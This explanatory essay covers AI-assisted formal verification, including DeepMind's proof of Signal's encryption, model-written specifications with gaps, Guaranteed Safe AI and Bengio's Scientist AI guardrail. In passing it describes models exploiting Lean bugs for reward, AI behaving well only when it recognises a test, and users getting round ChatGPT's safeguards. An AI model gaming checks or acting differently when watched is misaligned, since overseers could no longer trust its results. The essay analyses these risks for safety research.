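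*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that strong results in formal mathematics may not carry over to verified code. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that training AI to verify code is much harder than training it to do mathematics, because software is messier. The gap between the two may be closing. Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that sells AI tools for verifying code, claims that its agent Aleph solved 99.4 percent of a set of formal Putnam problems and 94 percent of a benchmark of real software. The company doesn't separate the effect of mathematical training from that of practice on code.

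#### The Signal proof

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had verified the core of Signal's encryption, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. It proved, among other properties, that a thief who briefly gets hold of a phone's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. People and models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents then wrote the proofs. The project took four weeks.

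The agents worked on the compiled program, so the proof also covers mistakes that a compiler might introduce. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million that connect it to the machine instructions. Nobody could read all of that, but the proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains, and a team of experts can read those.

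DeepMind found no new flaws in the code. To check that the method could detect flaws, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the program, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. The proof assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic components work. It also leaves out the rest of the app, so it would still be valid if someone added code there that secretly copied messages.

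The cost is hard to judge. DeepMind built on earlier verification work by Signal and would not disclose what it spent, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that a university team's tool repeated another Signal verification project in half a day for under $500, work that had taken three specialists five months.

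DeepMind's researchers wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort went into specifications, so eliminating the work of proving would save less than half of the remaining effort.

### Who writes the specification

Models could write the specifications too, but Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind does not want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, he compares this to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

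*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a flawed specification that a model wrote for a small program. The program was meant to swap capital and lower-case letters and leave other characters alone. For a lower-case letter, the specification required only that the result be a capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would have met it. For other characters, it allowed any result. The checking tool accepted this specification, and would also have accepted one with no requirements.

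One way to find such gaps is to deliberately break the program in many small ways and count how many of the broken versions fail the check. On a measure of this kind, the model's specification scored 0.36 and an exact one scored 0.94. The empty specification scored 0.09 only because the tool had trouble with one of the broken versions. DeepMind's test with the two old bugs uses the same idea. This approach finds a missing condition only if someone thinks of a fault that the condition would have ruled out.

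June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automatically generated specifications may give developers a false sense of security. Inc. Russia also quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by running its own tests. Verified software still needs ordinary testing, which can reveal problems nobody thought to specify.

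#### Answers that come with proofs

Some companies present checked proofs as a way to prevent false answers. Harmonic claims that its system Aristotle "replaces probabilistic guesses with provable solutions", in contrast to language models that are "prone to hallucinations" (*Harmonic Lands $100 Million Series B*, Silicon Valley Daily, 2025). The claim is sound for questions already in formal language. But most customers ask in English, so the system has to translate their questions and could do so incorrectly.

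A system can give a correct proof and still get the answer wrong if the statement it proves doesn't match the question. Suppose a shop raises a price of $100 by 10 percent and then cuts it by 10 percent. A system that takes both changes as 10 percent of the original price can prove that the price is back to $100, but on the usual reading it is now $99. Similarly, OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not certify every claim in its paper. A system confined to proofs also could not answer a question such as whom to hire, because that question has no agreed formal version.

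The proof checker can also fail. Lean has had bugs, though Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written its core in several languages, and the versions are unlikely to share a bug. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that laboratories will train models on whether Lean accepts their proofs, so models could exploit any such bug to earn reward, which is known as reward hacking.

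### Guaranteed safe AI

The Signal proof concerns what a program does inside a computer. An AI that drives a car or runs a power station also affects the world outside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to such systems. Christian Szegedy, an early advocate of autoformalisation, is one of the paper's 17 authors.

They argue that testing is not enough for systems that could do great harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Testing can also miss rare failures. A car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing a million-mile test without failing.

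A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. A self-driving car can illustrate them:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Here it assumes that the brakes respond within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Here the car must never hit a stationary object.
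- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car may need this distance to stop:

0.5*v* + *v*²/(2 × 5)

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the car's stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. A simple program can block any action by the AI that would leave the car too close to an obstacle to stop. A safety proof then covers that program and the brakes, and nobody has to understand the neural network that does the driving. This is a big advantage over reading a model's chain of thought, which may not reveal what the model will do.

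Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees: a proven limit on the probability of harm or, if that is out of reach, an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of the 17, goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He calls for systems in which the laws of physics make harm impossible, however clever the adversary, and he expects AI to transform formal verification. The Signal proof supports his expectation about verification, but it is not evidence that anyone can describe the physical world well enough to guarantee that harm is impossible.

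### Proofs about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs apply only to a simplified picture of the world. On ice, the car's brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second. It would then need 110 metres to stop, and a car that kept 50 metres away would crash even though the proof was correct. Dickson's own example is NASA's Perseverance lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that it would land safely on Mars.

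Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, makes a related complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time directly working out what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group behind the proposal, accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a model only has to be cautious. If it always assumes icy roads, the car will keep 110 metres away and be safe on dry roads too, without anyone measuring the ice. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the real braking with the model's prediction and hands control to a slower backup system if they differ. The proof then only has to cover the next moment, showing that the backup will still be able to stop the car. A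 commenter on Dickson's essay argues that Dickson attacks a straw man, for instance by supposing that a safety check on DNA would require simulating entire human bodies.

These replies are convincing for cars, railways and aircraft, where engineers know roughly how large the forces can be. They are much weaker for an AI that acts through people. Nobody knows how strongly a persuasive message could affect its reader, or how strongly a new trading strategy could affect a market. A model that covered every possible effect would rule out sending any message. There may also be no backup system that can undo the damage once someone has read a harmful message.

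### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still need a specification of what counts as safe. A car could satisfy the rule "never hit a stationary object" by staying in the garage or by stopping on a railway crossing. Engineers can add conditions to rule these out, because they know what they want from a car. For an AI that does many kinds of work, the condition would have to be that its effects are harmless, and nobody can yet state that formally. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to define in general, though they cite theoretical proposals for both.

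One could define an action as harmless if it leaves nobody worse off than if the AI had done nothing. That would forbid recommending the best candidate for a job, since the runner-up would have been better off without the recommendation. Allowing actions whose benefits outweigh their harms would fix this, but it would require weighing one person's losses against another's gains, and might permit serious injury to a few people for the convenience of many. The original definition also has the same flaw as the sorting specification that an empty list can satisfy, since an AI doctor that withholds a cure has done nothing and so counts as harmless.

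People can complete the specification for sorting because they agree on what a sorted list is. When they try to specify harm, they often notice a missing condition only after seeing the result. More capable AI may make this worse, because it can search through more actions and is more likely to find one that meets the specification in a way people don't want.

Researchers at DeepMind described the difficulty years ago. ZDNet's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* summarises their terms as the wish (what people want from a system), the design (the objective they actually give it) and the behaviour (what it does). A proof can show that the behaviour matches the design, but not that the design matches the wish. One of those researchers, Pushmeet Kohli, was also one of the presenters of the Signal proof, in which human experts had to judge for themselves whether the design matched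 the wish.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of them from data. An AI that must satisfy five specifications can exploit only a gap that all five share, but they will share one if their writers all overlook the same danger. A learned specification may contain errors that an AI can exploit, just as models learned to exploit neural scorers in training.

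Their more promising suggestion is to define harm separately for each setting. For example, an insulin pump must never exceed a certain dose, and a messaging program must never send a key unencrypted. Such rules can make particular systems much safer, including ones a hostile AI might attack, without a general definition of harm. The reply to critics is only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will succeed or solve every risk from AI.

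### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and another of the 17, has also proposed a way to judge harm without a formal definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that the danger comes from building agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty, but would take no actions. This system could help with research and serve as a guardrail on agents that other people build.

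As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were one in 10,000 and an agent took 20,000 independent actions, each just within the limit, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 86 percent.

People could ask the Scientist AI about harm in ordinary language, without defining it mathematically, but they would lose the proof. They would have to trust that the system interprets "harm" as they do and that its estimates are accurate, even for actions unlike any in its training data. Someone could also make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Its safety would therefore depend partly on who controls it and what they connect it to.
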